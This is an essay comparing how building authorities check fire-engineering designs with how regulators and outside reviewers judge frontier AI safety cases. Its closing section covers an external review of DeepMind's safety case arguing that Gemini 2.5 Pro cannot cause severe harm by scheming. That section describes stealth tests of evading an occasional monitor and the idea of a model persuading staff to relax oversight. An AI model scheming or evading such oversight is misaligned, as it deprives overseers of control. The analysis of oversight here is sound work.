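# Regulators who depend on developers' own experts: lessons from fire engineering for judging AI safety cases

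## What building authorities and AI regulators are asked to judge

Fire engineers predict how a fire would grow in a building, where the smoke would go and whether people could get out in time. A public body usually has to approve the design before construction starts. This building authority (called the authority having jurisdiction in the US and the verifier in Scotland) must decide whether to believe the engineer's prediction.

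AI regulators face a newer version of that job. Researchers, governments and some AI companies want frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to write a safety case for each system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone has to read it and approve or reject it. In both fields, the people who wrote the argument usually understand the technology better than the official who reads it.

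### From rules to predictions

For centuries building authorities had to predict very little. After the Great Fire of London in 1666, Charles II ordered Londoners to rebuild in brick or stone, and a magistrate could check compliance by looking at the house. Testing later made the rules more precise. Under the main American standard, which dates from 1918, a laboratory heats a wall or column in a furnace along a fixed temperature curve and records how many minutes it lasts. Building codes then set a minimum number of minutes for each part of a building. These rules are prescriptive, meaning that they specify the solution, such as the thickness of a wall or the greatest distance to an exit, and the official only has to compare the building with the rule.

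Some of the numbers have odd histories. When fire broke out at the Empire Palace Theatre in Edinburgh in 1911, the audience of 3,000 got out in about two and a half minutes. A 1934 Home Office manual cited the escape, and according to the Built Environment Journal, two and a half minutes became the recommended time for emptying a place of public entertainment because of that one evacuation. Spinardi, Bisby and Torero (2016), in *A Review of Sociological Issues in Fire Safety Regulation*, mention a British rule that keeps escape routes 4.5 metres from openings such as escalators. Many skilled fire engineers do not know where it came from. Law and Beever (1994), in *Magic Numbers And Golden Rules*, complained that people accepted such figures without question.

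Fire deaths fell, so the rules seem to have worked, but designers objected to their cost and rigidity. By the end of the 1970s the building regulations for England and Wales were 307 pages long, and an unusual building could still fall outside all of them.

Norman Foster's practice designed a passenger hall for Stansted, London's third airport, that covered about 32,000 square metres on one level, was 13 metres high and had few internal fire walls. The regulations did not permit so large an undivided space without a special relaxation, as the fire engineer Margaret Law recalls in her collected papers (Law (2002), in *Engineering Fire Safety*). Law, who worked for Arup, the engineering firm on the project, proposed housing the shops, banks and cafés in "open cabins". Each open-sided cabin would have its own sprinklers and smoke extraction, so that a fire inside would stay small and most of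 its smoke would leave through a duct.

Arup then had to show that people would get out. Waters (1989) describes the calculation in *Stansted Terminal Building and Early Atrium Studies*. The engineers assumed a fire in the middle of the hall floor that started at 3 square metres and doubled in area every four minutes. In one version, firefighters held it at 9 square metres, which gives a heat output of about 2 megawatts on the paper's figures for fuel and burning time. In the other, nobody fought it. A computer model divided the air in the hall into thousands of cells and calculated how the hot gas would flow between them. It predicted that 6 to 7 metres of clear air would remain above the floor ten minutes after detection.

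To model how people would leave, Arup used timings of passengers leaving the baggage hall of an existing airport, including one who stopped to change contact lenses. A second program simulated a crowd moving to the exits at those speeds, and the hall emptied in about four and a half minutes. The design failed the regulations because that was roughly twice the escape time they set, although by the engineers' own calculation people had more than five minutes to spare.

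In 1985, new regulations for England and Wales replaced the old rulebook with what Law calls "a few simple functional statements" about what a building has to achieve. Many designers still followed official guidance on how to meet them. They could also submit a performance-based design, which is made for one building and which the authority approves because analysis predicts it will be safe enough. The United States, Australia and New Zealand introduced similar options.

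An official who receives such a design must now judge whether it will work, not just whether it follows the rules. Spinardi and his co-authors describe this as a change from judging the law to judging the laws of science. At Stansted, for example, an official would have to judge whether a fire that doubles every four minutes was a severe enough test, and whether it was reasonable to assume, as both versions did, that the smoke extraction never broke down. The simulated crowd waited 30 seconds before moving, although the median passenger in the baggage hall had taken 39 seconds to gather their things. The nine-second difference hardly matters with so much clear air overhead, but it takes some knowledge of smoke and crowds to see which of these assumptions the result depends on.

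### Why only predictions need deep knowledge

*Fire safety regulation* (Spinardi, 2016) sorts regulation by what the regulator has to find out. Some regulators measure outcomes. For example, an inspector can sample the waste water from a paper mill without knowing how the mill works. Others check that prescribed techniques are used, such as the best available technology in a factory or walls around a staircase. Others try to judge predicted performance, as aviation regulators do when they assess whether each safety-critical system on a new airliner will fail no more than once in a billion hours of flight.

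A regulator who measures outcomes needs a reliable instrument but doesn't need to understand the process that produces those outcomes. However, some bad outcomes have to occur before the regulator can detect them, which people will tolerate from a brewery's drains but not from airliners or new drugs. Where the law prescribes techniques, the people who wrote the rule have already done the hard thinking. Checking compliance can still be fiddly because long codes need interpreting, but the main skill is knowing the code, which officials often know better than designers do.

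A regulator judging a prediction has no measurement to check yet and no rule to compare the design against. They have only the designer's reasoning to go on, so they have to know the science well enough to notice where that reasoning fails.

AI regulators have a similar choice. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe two ways to enforce a duty to manage risk. A regulator can write specific rules, such as requiring certain safety tests or training techniques. Or it can let developers choose their own methods and use a safety case to decide whether they have done enough. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI, mainly because the technology moves too fast, and experts understand it too poorly, for specific rules to stay adequate. They would still add specific rules for the better-understood risks. Waiting to measure outcomes is hardly an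 option, because the harms they have in mind involve tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### What is in a safety case

Safety cases grew out of a dissatisfaction much like the one with building codes. Companies in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries used to demonstrate that a plant or vehicle was safe by showing that it followed set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires them to do so. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer can cite test results and proof that it followed good practice, but it must also explain why these show that the system is safe enough.

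Fire engineers will find the table's layout familiar. It sets the Stansted analysis beside an illustrative AI safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched without claiming it would pass a real review.

| Part | Fire analysis for Stansted (Waters) | Sketch of an AI safety case (Buhl and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Passengers can leave the hall safely if a fire breaks out | The yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million |
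| Argument | Everyone is out in about 4.5 minutes, and at 10 minutes the smoke is still far above head height | The system is not capable enough to cause such harm, because it stays below a set of capability limits |
| Evidence | Smoke simulation; timings of real passengers | Tests for dangerous capabilities; reports from outside testers; expert views on where the limits belong |
| Assumptions | Smoke extraction works; people set off after 30 seconds | Later improvements stay within a set margin, including a year's expected gains from better prompting and added software |
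| Context of use | This hall, with its shops in sprinklered cabins | Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an automated monitor flags suspected misuse to staff |

Buhl and colleagues group the last two rows under "scope" because both define the conditions in which the argument holds. In either field, a change to those conditions can invalidate the approval. If furniture fills the Stansted hall, or people can download the AI model and run it without the monitor, the analysis no longer describes the building or AI system in use.

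At Stansted the top claim compared two times, four and a half minutes and ten minutes, and the hard part was judging whether each figure was right. The top claim for an AI system may be that a catastrophe has less than a one in ten million chance of happening in a year, which no test can show directly. The reviewer has to accept a chain of reasoning from what the model could do in a test to what people might do with it in the world. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to make looser claims, such as that the model stays under certain capability thresholds, and somebody then has to judge whether those thresholds are set correctly.

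### Expertise asymmetry

Spinardi uses the term "expertise asymmetry" for the problem that regulators understand a technology less well than the people they regulate, and so have to rely on those people's data and analysis. He thinks this is close to inevitable. Technologies keep getting more specialised while many governments grow less willing to pay for oversight, and in Britain the fall in fire deaths has made it even harder to argue for spending more on fire regulation. Spinardi (2019), in *Performance Based Design, Expertise Asymmetry, and Professionalism*, concludes that most regulators lack the knowledge to question claims that rest on complex modelling.

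An authority that cannot follow a calculation may insist on the prescriptive rules, because it knows those, and reject a safe design. Or it may approve a dangerous one. Spinardi also worries about officials who do not realise how little they understand, and he blames the increasingly polished graphics that come with simulations. Arup's engineers were already making a colour animation of the Stansted evacuation in the 1980s, showing smoke and people moving together, and Waters recommends such films to improve communication between designers and the people who check their work. Both may be right, because a film can help an official understand what the engineers are claiming without helping to establish whether it is true.

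Arup's choice of smoke model at Stansted probably helped more. The firm had its own model but used one from the Fire Research Station, a government laboratory, because it expected the authorities to find those results easier to evaluate. Researchers outside the firm had built that model and compared it with experiments, so the authorities did not have to take Arup's word for the model as well as the design.

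Buhl and colleagues see AI developers' superior knowledge as a reason to prefer safety cases over rules, since it is more efficient for the better-informed party to work out what safety requires. But they acknowledge that a regulator that no longer has to write the rules may never build its own expertise, and so may depend even more on industry when it reviews safety cases. They also note that safety cases have worked in other industries only where a capable body reviewed them. A regulator that adopts safety cases because it knows less than developers will therefore struggle to judge them.

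### Competence and independence

To reach its own judgement, a regulator needs both competence (enough knowledge to tell a good argument from a bad one) and independence (no stake in the answer), and it can have either without the other.

In the United States, outside experts advise on a new drug when the evidence is finely balanced. They know the subject because they work in it, but Spinardi points out that for the same reason they will most likely have research money from the drug industry, and some own shares. By contrast, a town's building officer who has to judge a smoke simulation may have no stake in whether the building goes ahead but be unable to tell whether the simulation is any good.

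The same trade-off exists inside AI companies. An internal safety team works with the models every day but answers to the developer. Buhl and colleagues observe that a more detached reviewer, such as an ethics board, may have less time and less hands-on knowledge. They suggest paying government reviewers more than usual to attract people from the private sector. That would bring in expertise, but it would not ensure that the recruits could be hard on their former colleagues.

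### Where the two fields differ

Fire scientists have had longer than AI researchers to find their mistakes. In 1990 a fire burned for hours in a half-finished steel building at Broadgate in London and reached more than 1,000°C. Regulators had assumed that steel should stay below about 550°C, and parts of the frame had no fire protection yet, but the building stood. The steel industry, which had an interest in the result, then helped fund full-scale tests at Cardington in the 1990s. Engineers generally took the tests to show that steel buildings needed less protection than the rules required.

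Other parts of the science have done worse when tested. In 2006 researchers furnished a flat in a Glasgow tower block that was due for demolition, set it alight, and asked seven specialist research groups to predict the fire from the starting conditions alone. Spinardi and colleagues report that one simulation came reasonably close to the rate at which the fire gave off heat, one was 100% too high, and the rest were 30% to 90% too low. The Stansted analysis avoided this weakness because its engineers chose the fire themselves and used the computer only to predict where the smoke would go, but their choice of fire was still a matter of judgement.

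Still, a fire reviewer can look up results like these to learn which predictions to distrust, while an AI reviewer has much less to look up. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI safety cases had no established method, that experts disagreed about how much assurance existing tests gave, and that even developers could not explain mechanistically how their systems worked. Unlike a steel beam, an AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested.

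The other difference is that AI systems change faster than buildings. Historic England's *An interior view of the new terminal building at Stansted Airport* (1991) dates the first work on site to April 1986 and the opening to March 1991, almost five years later. The shops in such a building change, but the height of the roof doesn't, so an analysis that depends on it can hold for decades. AI systems change within months. Developers retrain them and connect them to new tools, and users discover ways around the safeguards. Buhl and colleagues therefore want developers to keep revising a safety case after release, at regular intervals or when something calls it into question. A building authority can often judge a design once, but an AI regulator would have to reassess a system repeatedly, and what its staff learned from one system might not help much with the next.

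## How a fire engineering design is checked and what a reviewer can miss

In 2017 a fire consultancy drew up the fire design for a new warehouse in Helsingborg, Sweden. The building was 250 metres long and 115 metres wide, with a two-storey office attached. The longest walk to an exit was 92 metres, and the designer read the official guidance as allowing 45. The consultancy therefore submitted a performance-based design, with a computer simulation of the smoke and a calculation of how long people would take to leave.

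Johansson (2019), in *Round Robin av ett byggprocessärende*, later used this design for an experiment. He removed the names and a fire engine road along the back of the warehouse, then asked nine Swedish fire services to review the altered design as if it were a real application. In Sweden, a municipal building committee decides whether construction may start, but it commonly asks the fire service for advice. One reviewer from each service had a month to reply. Because all nine had the same documents, their replies give a rare view of what one reviewer catches and another misses.

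### From brief to decision

Authorities' requirements vary, but a performance-based design should begin with a brief. In *Fire Safety Engineering The Methods Report*, Lange, Torero and colleagues describe engineering design as a response to a brief that sets out what the finished thing has to do. In fire engineering, that includes a level of safety the parties have agreed on. An authority that takes part at this stage can object to a method before anyone has spent money on it.

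Fire engineering designs often have no brief. In *Feasibility of a Centralized Hub for Verification of Complex Fire Engineered Solutions*, Meacham (2018) considered for the Scottish Government whether a national body should help local authorities check complex designs. Meacham cites a New Zealand audit of 25 fire engineering reports, only one of which included a brief.

A fire can start almost anywhere, so the engineer next picks a few fire scenarios intended to be severe enough to represent all the others. Each scenario specifies where the fire starts, what burns and which protection fails. The engineer then assigns each scenario a design fire, which is the assumed heat output over time.

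Engineers usually simulate the fire next. Most use the Fire Dynamics Simulator, a free program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that calculates cell by cell, as the Stansted model did. A separate calculation covers how people notice the fire, decide to leave and reach the exits.

A fire assessment also needs limits for what counts as dangerous. New Zealand's building code required the engineers who assessed Te Papa, the national museum, to treat conditions as untenable once visitors could see less than 10 metres or had breathed in roughly 30% of an incapacitating dose of carbon monoxide. Elsewhere, the engineer may have to propose the limits. Spinardi and colleagues quote a criticism that the performance option in the American Life Safety Code lists the factors a designer should consider but gives no figures for the design fire or the pass mark. The designer then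 proposes both the building and the test it has to pass, and the authority has to judge the two together.

Finally, the engineer writes everything up, and the authority approves the design, refuses it or asks for changes. This can involve a lot of discussion. Three of the Helsingborg reviewers told Johansson that in a real case they would have contacted the designer before writing a formal reply, and perhaps settled the simpler questions then.

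### Available and required escape time

Most of these reports centre on a comparison of two times. The available safe egress time, or ASET, runs from the start of the fire until conditions become untenable. The required safe egress time, or RSET, is how long people need to get out, including the time before the alarm sounds, the time spent working out what is happening and gathering belongings, and the time spent walking and queueing. A design passes if ASET exceeds RSET by an agreed margin.

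ASET depends heavily on how fast the fire grows. Engineers often assume that

Q = αt²

where Q is the heat output in kilowatts, t is the time in seconds and α is a growth rate. The usual categories include "medium" growth, with α = 0.0117 kW/s², and "fast" growth, with α = 0.0469, which is four times as high.

Suppose a hall becomes untenable when the fire reaches 3 megawatts, about what one furnished living room gave off in a test in Glasgow. A real analysis would calculate the smoke instead of using a single cut-off, but the cut-off keeps the arithmetic simple. Rearranging the formula gives t = √(Q/α). A medium fire reaches 3 megawatts after √(3000/0.0117), or about 506 seconds, and a fast fire reaches it after about 253 seconds.

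If people need 300 seconds to leave, the medium fire gives them 206 seconds to spare. With the fast fire, the last of them still need another 47 seconds to get out when the hall becomes untenable. The two calculations use the same building, crowd and exits, and differ only in how fast the fire is assumed to grow.

A fast fire would also set off the alarm sooner, which helps a little. If the detectors respond at a given heat output and a medium fire triggers them after 60 seconds, a fast fire triggers them after 30. People are then out by 270 seconds, and the design fails by 17 seconds instead of 47.

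The design fails if α is greater than 3000/300², or about 0.033. If the authority wants ASET to be one and a half times RSET, the limit falls to about 0.015, only a quarter above the medium rate. Whether a margin of 206 seconds is generous therefore depends on how sure anyone can be that the contents of the hall will burn at a medium rate.

An official who doesn't know how a building's contents burn can only check where the engineer got the figure for the design fire, and the engineer may have used it out of habit. Meacham imagines a firm that routinely uses a 3-megawatt design fire and asks who inside the firm would challenge it.

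### What the nine reviewers noticed

A careful official with no training in fire can check quite a lot. The table separates those checks from the ones that need knowledge of fire, smoke or crowds.

| Part of the design | A careful non-specialist can check that | It takes a specialist to judge whether |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | The report lists them and gives reasons for each | A worse fire is missing |
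| Design fire | The growth rate and peak output match the cited source | That source suits the contents of this building |
| Smoke model | The report names the program and its main settings | The cells are small enough, and the program suits this kind of space |
| Escape | The stages add up, and the exits match the drawings | People would really set off as soon as the engineer assumes |
| Margin | ASET exceeds RSET by the agreed amount | The margin covers the doubt in everything above |

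Johansson's reviewers raised more than 40 points about the warehouse, many of them overlapping. The most common objection to the engineer's analysis, made by seven of the nine reviewers, was that the longest walk was 92 metres, whereas the national recommendations for performance-based designs give 80 as the maximum. Anyone with both documents could have seen this with very little knowledge of fire.

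Far fewer reviewers questioned the engineering. Four commented on the inputs to the smoke simulation, and most of the sharpest points were each raised by only one reviewer. One noticed that the simulated fire blocked no exits, so it was probably not the worst case. The same reviewer doubted the assumed reaction time, because people at the far end of such a large building may not see the fire. Another wanted a scenario with a fire bigger than 2 megawatts, since one of the calculated evacuations lasted more than 1,000 seconds. By the formula above, a medium fire left to grow passes 2 megawatts in about seven minutes. A third asked how long the steel or timber frame would stand, given that it had no fire rating, and why the designer had not tested how the result changed with different inputs.

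That last request may be the most useful one for a reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge the engineer's inputs. An official who can't say whether α should be 0.0117 can still ask the engineer to rerun the calculation with a higher value and show the result.

At least four reviewers would have withheld permission to start until the designer fixed something, though they disagreed about what. One ran a spot check on the analysis, was not satisfied, and wanted a certified expert to go through it. At the other extreme, Johansson reports only one comment from one reviewer, that the fire alarm should follow the eighth version of the alarm standard instead of the seventh. The replies ran from half a page to six pages.

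Johansson did not try to judge who was right, and a long reply isn't necessarily a good one. But all nine reviewers were trained fire engineers who had volunteered, which suggests they were more interested than usual in this sort of work, and nine generalist building officials would probably have noticed less.

### How far the simulations can be wrong

None of the nine reran the simulation. How much that matters depends on how wrong a competent engineer's simulation can be.

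The best evidence comes from a 2006 test fire in a Glasgow tower block that seven groups tried to predict. *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test One* (Rein, Torero and colleagues, 2009) reports that the groups had far more information than designers usually get. The organisers gave them a measured plan of the furniture, 50 photographs, the heat output of a replica sofa burned in a laboratory, and the time when someone would break a window from outside. They asked for the most accurate forecast possible, with no safety factors.

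The fire began in a wastepaper basket beside the sofa and spread to a bookcase after about four and a half minutes. At five minutes the living room reached flashover, the point at which almost everything exposed in a room catches fire nearly at once and anyone still inside is unlikely to survive.

The groups submitted ten simulations. One predicted flashover at 290 seconds, close to the measured 300. Four predicted it between 80 and 200 seconds, four between 720 and 850, and one predicted no flashover. A designer relying on any of the last five would have expected people to have at least twelve minutes before flashover. Predictions of the highest average smoke temperature ranged from 200°C to 1,150°C, compared with a measured 750°C.

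Fires vary, but this one was fairly repeatable. The researchers burned an identical flat two floors below with a different supply of air and less fuel in the basket, and flashover came within ten seconds of when it had in the first fire. The groups also used similar software, with eight of the ten simulations run on the same program. Rein and colleagues attributed most of the scatter to the inputs. Each group had to decide how readily the furniture would ignite and how fast flames would spread across it, and the published figures for both vary widely.

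A simulation could match one measurement and still be far off on others. The simulation that predicted flashover to within ten seconds underestimated the smoke temperature by 250°C. The one that best matched the heat output predicted flashover two minutes too early and overestimated some local temperatures by up to 200% during the fire's growth. A reviewer who checked either simulation against a single measurement could have judged it accurate.

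Modellers later reproduced the fire, but only after they had seen the measurements and repeatedly adjusted their inputs. Even then, *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One* (Rein, Jahn and Torero, 2011) reports differences of 10% to 50% for the average temperature of the hot layer, and of 20% to 200% at particular points in the room. In most published comparisons between fire models and experiments, the modeller already knows the experimental results. So when a design report cites a validation study to support its software, a reviewer should ask whether the modellers had seen the results beforehand.

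Designers usually choose the fire themselves, as Arup did at Stansted, so the program has less to predict than it did for the groups in Glasgow. Rein and colleagues think current models are good at predicting heat and smoke away from the flames, provided the heat output is right.

Researchers at Lund University gave this narrower task to practising engineers from eight Swedish consultancies. The engineers simulated a pan of burning heptane, 80 centimetres across, in a three-room flat, and the organisers told them how fast the fuel had burned. One left an ampersand out of the input file, so the program used its default fuel, propane. Two made the fire half as strong as it should have been because they had not adjusted for the size of the pan. Another modelled the walls as losing no heat and got temperatures almost 300 degrees above everyone else's. Even without that result, the lowest temperature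 rise in the room with the fire was about 45% below the highest. When the engineers got the heat output right, their predicted temperatures were fairly close to the measured ones.

Nobody paid the engineers for this, and they may have checked their work less carefully than they would for a client. Some of the spread may also be no worse than the variation between real fires. *A Study of Reproducibility of a Full-Scale Multi-Room Compartment Fire Experiment* reports that temperature rises in repeated tests in a three-room set-up at the university varied by 7% to 35% either side of the average. But a missing ampersand is an error in the input file, and an authority that receives only a printed report cannot find it. The authority would need the file and somebody who can read it.

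In a later exercise, reported in *A Round Robin of fire modelling for performance-based design* (2021), Johansson, Anderson and colleagues specified the fire's heat output directly and asked nine engineers how long people in a theatre would have before conditions became critical. Their answers still differed by up to 60 seconds, and their estimates of when sprinklers would start in a warehouse differed by up to 110 seconds. The organisers accept that engineers can reasonably model the same thing differently, but considered some of the choices questionable. If an authority accepts a margin of less than a minute, a theatre like this one could pass or fail depending on which engineer the owner hires.

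### Who does the checking in Scotland

In Scotland, 32 local authority verifiers check fire engineering designs. In research for the Scottish Government in 2016, Meacham found that their ability to handle fire engineering varied widely. HKA's *Time to set new fire safety benchmarks* (2019) quotes his conclusion that "resources are lacking for the comprehensive review of 'significant' designs". Few independent fire engineers were available to help.

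When Meacham returned to the subject in 2018, he thought, after a limited number of conversations, that little had changed apart from some progress towards recognised qualifications. He blamed the designers and the system as well as the verifiers. Fire engineers in Scotland varied widely in competence, and no prescribed qualification identified the good ones, so a verifier could not accept a design just because of who had signed it. Some engineers followed only parts of the published guides, and many reports gave too little detail for a reader to tell whether a method suited the building. Verifiers were unsure how closely to check a design, which led to delays and inconsistent decisions.

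It isn't obvious what a verifier ought to know. Meacham doubts that any single fire engineer has all the expertise a complex building can require. This may include combustion, how a structure behaves when heated, how people react to an alarm, and the software for each. An authority that hired a very good fire engineer could still need help with some designs.

Meacham therefore proposed three levels for assessing a building's fire strategy, each with minimum qualifications and competence, according to a summary of his 2017 report by LABSS, the association of Scottish local authority building standards services. He did not think that every verifier should have to meet the standard of a chartered fire engineer, because so much of their work is about things other than fire engineering. The Scottish Government's *Building standards* competency framework now defines the competence each role in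 the verification service needs.

A scheme of this kind depends on the first person to open the file recognising when a design is beyond their expertise. This is easier to recognise with a 40-page smoke simulation than with a short, confidently worded report whose weak point is one assumed fire growth rate.

### Refusing good designs and passing weak ones

Reviewers who can't follow an analysis may reject a sound design or approve a dangerous one, and they are much more likely to hear about the first mistake. A developer whose design has been held up for months will complain, but a dangerous design can go unnoticed for a building's whole life, because most buildings never have a serious fire. Even after a fire, as Spinardi and colleagues point out, investigators may overlook the engineering's role.

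The danger of delay or rejection, which developers call "approvals risk", also deters them from departing from the guidance, even where it fits a building badly. HKA, a consultancy with an interest in seeing more engineered designs, complains that even relatively simple ones are hard to get approved, partly because local authorities lack the expertise to review them.

Many authorities ask whether the new design is at least as safe as one that follows the rules. One of the Swedish reviewers told Johansson that this was their main focus, and that consultants often forgot to make the case. American codes commonly require the same comparison. It seems manageable for officials who aren't specialists, since it starts from rules they already know.

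Nobody measured how safe the rules were. Lange and colleagues describe the consequences in Australia. The national code's performance requirements are too vague to test a design against, so engineers and officials use the standard solution for the most similar type of building as the pass mark, although nobody has shown that this solution is safe enough for a building outside its type. The code also lets a designer follow the rules for some parts of a building and engineer the others, so each part may pass its own check without anybody verifying that the whole strategy works.

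Authorities rely partly on personal trust to make up for the limits of their review. They find it easier to approve a novel design from people they have dealt with for years, and Spinardi and colleagues note that engineering firms sometimes hire former fire officers partly for their contacts. A good record is evidence of competence, but fires are so rare that a long run of approved buildings mostly shows that an engineer is good at getting approval.

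### Codespeak

Officials who know little about fire science may know the building code extremely well, and other people can easily mistake knowledge of the code for knowledge of fire. Fluency in the language of regulation is called "codespeak". Firefighters base their authority on the fires they have fought, and scientists base theirs on experiments. People who write and apply the rules may never have seen a room burn, but they can speak with more certainty than either group and with the law behind them.

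Fire resistance ratings show how this can mislead. Everyone in the approvals process talks about 60-minute doors and 120-minute walls, but these figures are furnace test results and don't predict how long a door or wall will hold back a real fire. Margaret Law, the engineer behind the Stansted cabins, wrote in 1981 that the test's heating curve was "not representative of a real fire in a real building". The ratings work tolerably well for ranking one wall against another, which is all the prescriptive rules need. But according to Spinardi and colleagues, engineers sometimes use them in performance-based designs as though they described what will happen in a fire, often because they have no better data. An official who knows the code well can confirm that the wall has the right rating without the two sides ever discussing the fire it will face.

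Reviewers can also trust simulations too readily. Sociologists of technology use the term "uncertainty trough" for the tendency of people who use a technology to trust it more than the people who built it do. Fire modellers know where the physics is unreliable. Spinardi and colleagues suspect that people who encounter the models only in the approvals process have fewer doubts. One reviewer in Johansson's survey wrote that, for performance-based designs, they trust the engineers' calculations to be correct, partly because calculating is the engineers' job and partly because the fire service has neither the data nor the software to check them.

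## How an AI safety case is checked and what an outsider can miss

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument was more explicit than most that developers make public, so outsiders could examine it step by step, and six of them spent three months doing so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes their methods and findings.

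### DeepMind's argument

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it has aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm even if it were misaligned, because it lacked the necessary abilities. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model had no unintended aims, which is very hard to do.

According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around the checks that people place on a model, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model did not have enough of one or the other.

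Write H for severe harm through scheming, S for enough stealth and A for enough situational awareness. The argument is then:

1. H requires both S and A.
2. The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
3. Therefore the model cannot bring about H.

A reviewer can confirm in a minute that the conclusion follows. It takes far longer to judge whether the first two lines are true.

DeepMind supported the first line by comparing AI with human employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to do either. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus.

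The second line relies on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real danger. DeepMind built five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes an example of each. In the stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and has to resolve as many tickets as it can under rules that slow it down, while a separate system checks occasionally. In the awareness test, the model's settings limit how much it can write at a time, and it can finish a longer task only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

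DeepMind's safety case holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness. If a reviewer is 90% sure that it lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness, the chance that it has both is 1% (10% of 10%) only if the two judgements would go wrong for unrelated reasons. If one flaw spoiled both sets of tests, the chance could be as high as 10%.

Barrett and colleagues also doubt that a model would need both awareness and stealth to be dangerous. People might give a model with little awareness the information it lacks, and a model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. Barrett and colleagues would want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities.

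### Six reviewers and four person-months

The team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case. Each member spent about a day a week on the work, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before the team started, and could comment on a draft near the end. The team had much less contact with DeepMind than METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had with the AI company Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports.

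The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which lays out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A developer who cites a test result must also argue why it supports the claim. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts or counter-arguments that would invalidate a step if left unanswered. No credible doubt that could change the conclusion should remain. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, also co-wrote the method's 2021 manifesto, so the team was unlikely to be lenient about departures from it.

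Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's opinion would steer the others. The team then worked out what the case covered and checked its logic. Two members took half the argument each and criticised each other's work. The team also wrote its own description of the system, identified four ways it might cause severe harm, and searched for counter-examples to DeepMind's claims. It then wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case did not justify its conclusion. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of people defending their own work. They do not report rerunning DeepMind's tests, although DeepMind had made them public.

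On first reading, the team's members together noticed much of what they eventually reported. Those with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance noticed more. As with the Helsingborg warehouse, a regulator that gave the document to one official would probably have missed a good deal. Even this team ran out of time to pursue some of its early doubts. One was that DeepMind had treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be able to do it partly.

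### What DeepMind left undefined

DeepMind never defined "severe harm", though in another paper it had described such harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold, so they adapted one from a New York law and a British government risk scale. They counted harm as severe if a single incident caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

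The main claim did not quite match the text around it either. In the diagram of the argument, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned. DeepMind described the model in the abstract as "almost certainly incapable", and elsewhere limited the argument to harm through scheming. Through brief contact with DeepMind, the reviewers came to understand that it had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Without that contact, they might have blamed the mismatch on careless drafting.

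It was also unclear whether the claim was about Gemini alone or Gemini together with the tools, memory and other software that let it act. A building authority would have a similar problem if a fire engineer left out the height of the ceiling. The reviewers described a system with 11 components, including the people who assign and review the work, the access controls and the monitors. They thought DeepMind's tests examined only one, the language model itself. That may be slightly harsh, since at least in later tests Google ran the model inside software that helped it plan and reflect.

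DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs products that billions of people use, so the possible damage depends heavily on which meaning is intended.

The case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but DeepMind named no measurable sign that would show when it had expired. During those months, its engineers would be trying to improve abilities that the case depended on the model lacking, such as planning and understanding its situation, because they make a model a better product.

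Most basically, the reviewers were unsure what the safety case was for. They listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a release decision to heading off regulation, and could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. They judged it by the standards for a document that supports a real decision, so some of their criticism is less damaging if DeepMind only meant to show what such an argument might look like. They also describe the gaps in the case as typical of the field.

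The table separates what the team could establish by reading from what it would have had to ask.

| Subject | What the reviewers established from published text | What only Google could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | DeepMind did not state which decision the case supported | Whether anyone relied on it when releasing the model |
| Setting | "Internal deployment" had no definition | Which teams used the model, for what, and with what access |
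| Oversight | DeepMind offered an analogy with employees in place of the threat modelling it cited | How often human reviewers and automated monitors catch problems in practice |
| Tests | Nine of the eleven awareness tests were much alike | Logs of the model's work in real deployment, to compare with the tests |
| Remaining risk | DeepMind listed doubts without estimating their size | Any private estimates, hazard records or safety targets |

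The reviewers note that a closer working relationship would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months building substitutes for documents that may already have existed inside Google.

Barrett and colleagues also relied heavily on DeepMind's openness. DeepMind had already disclosed ten of the 20 defeaters they listed, including that its human comparison results were few and noisy. A developer that disclosed fewer doubts would have been harder to criticise, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that publishing criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases at all.

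### Disasters that needed no stealth

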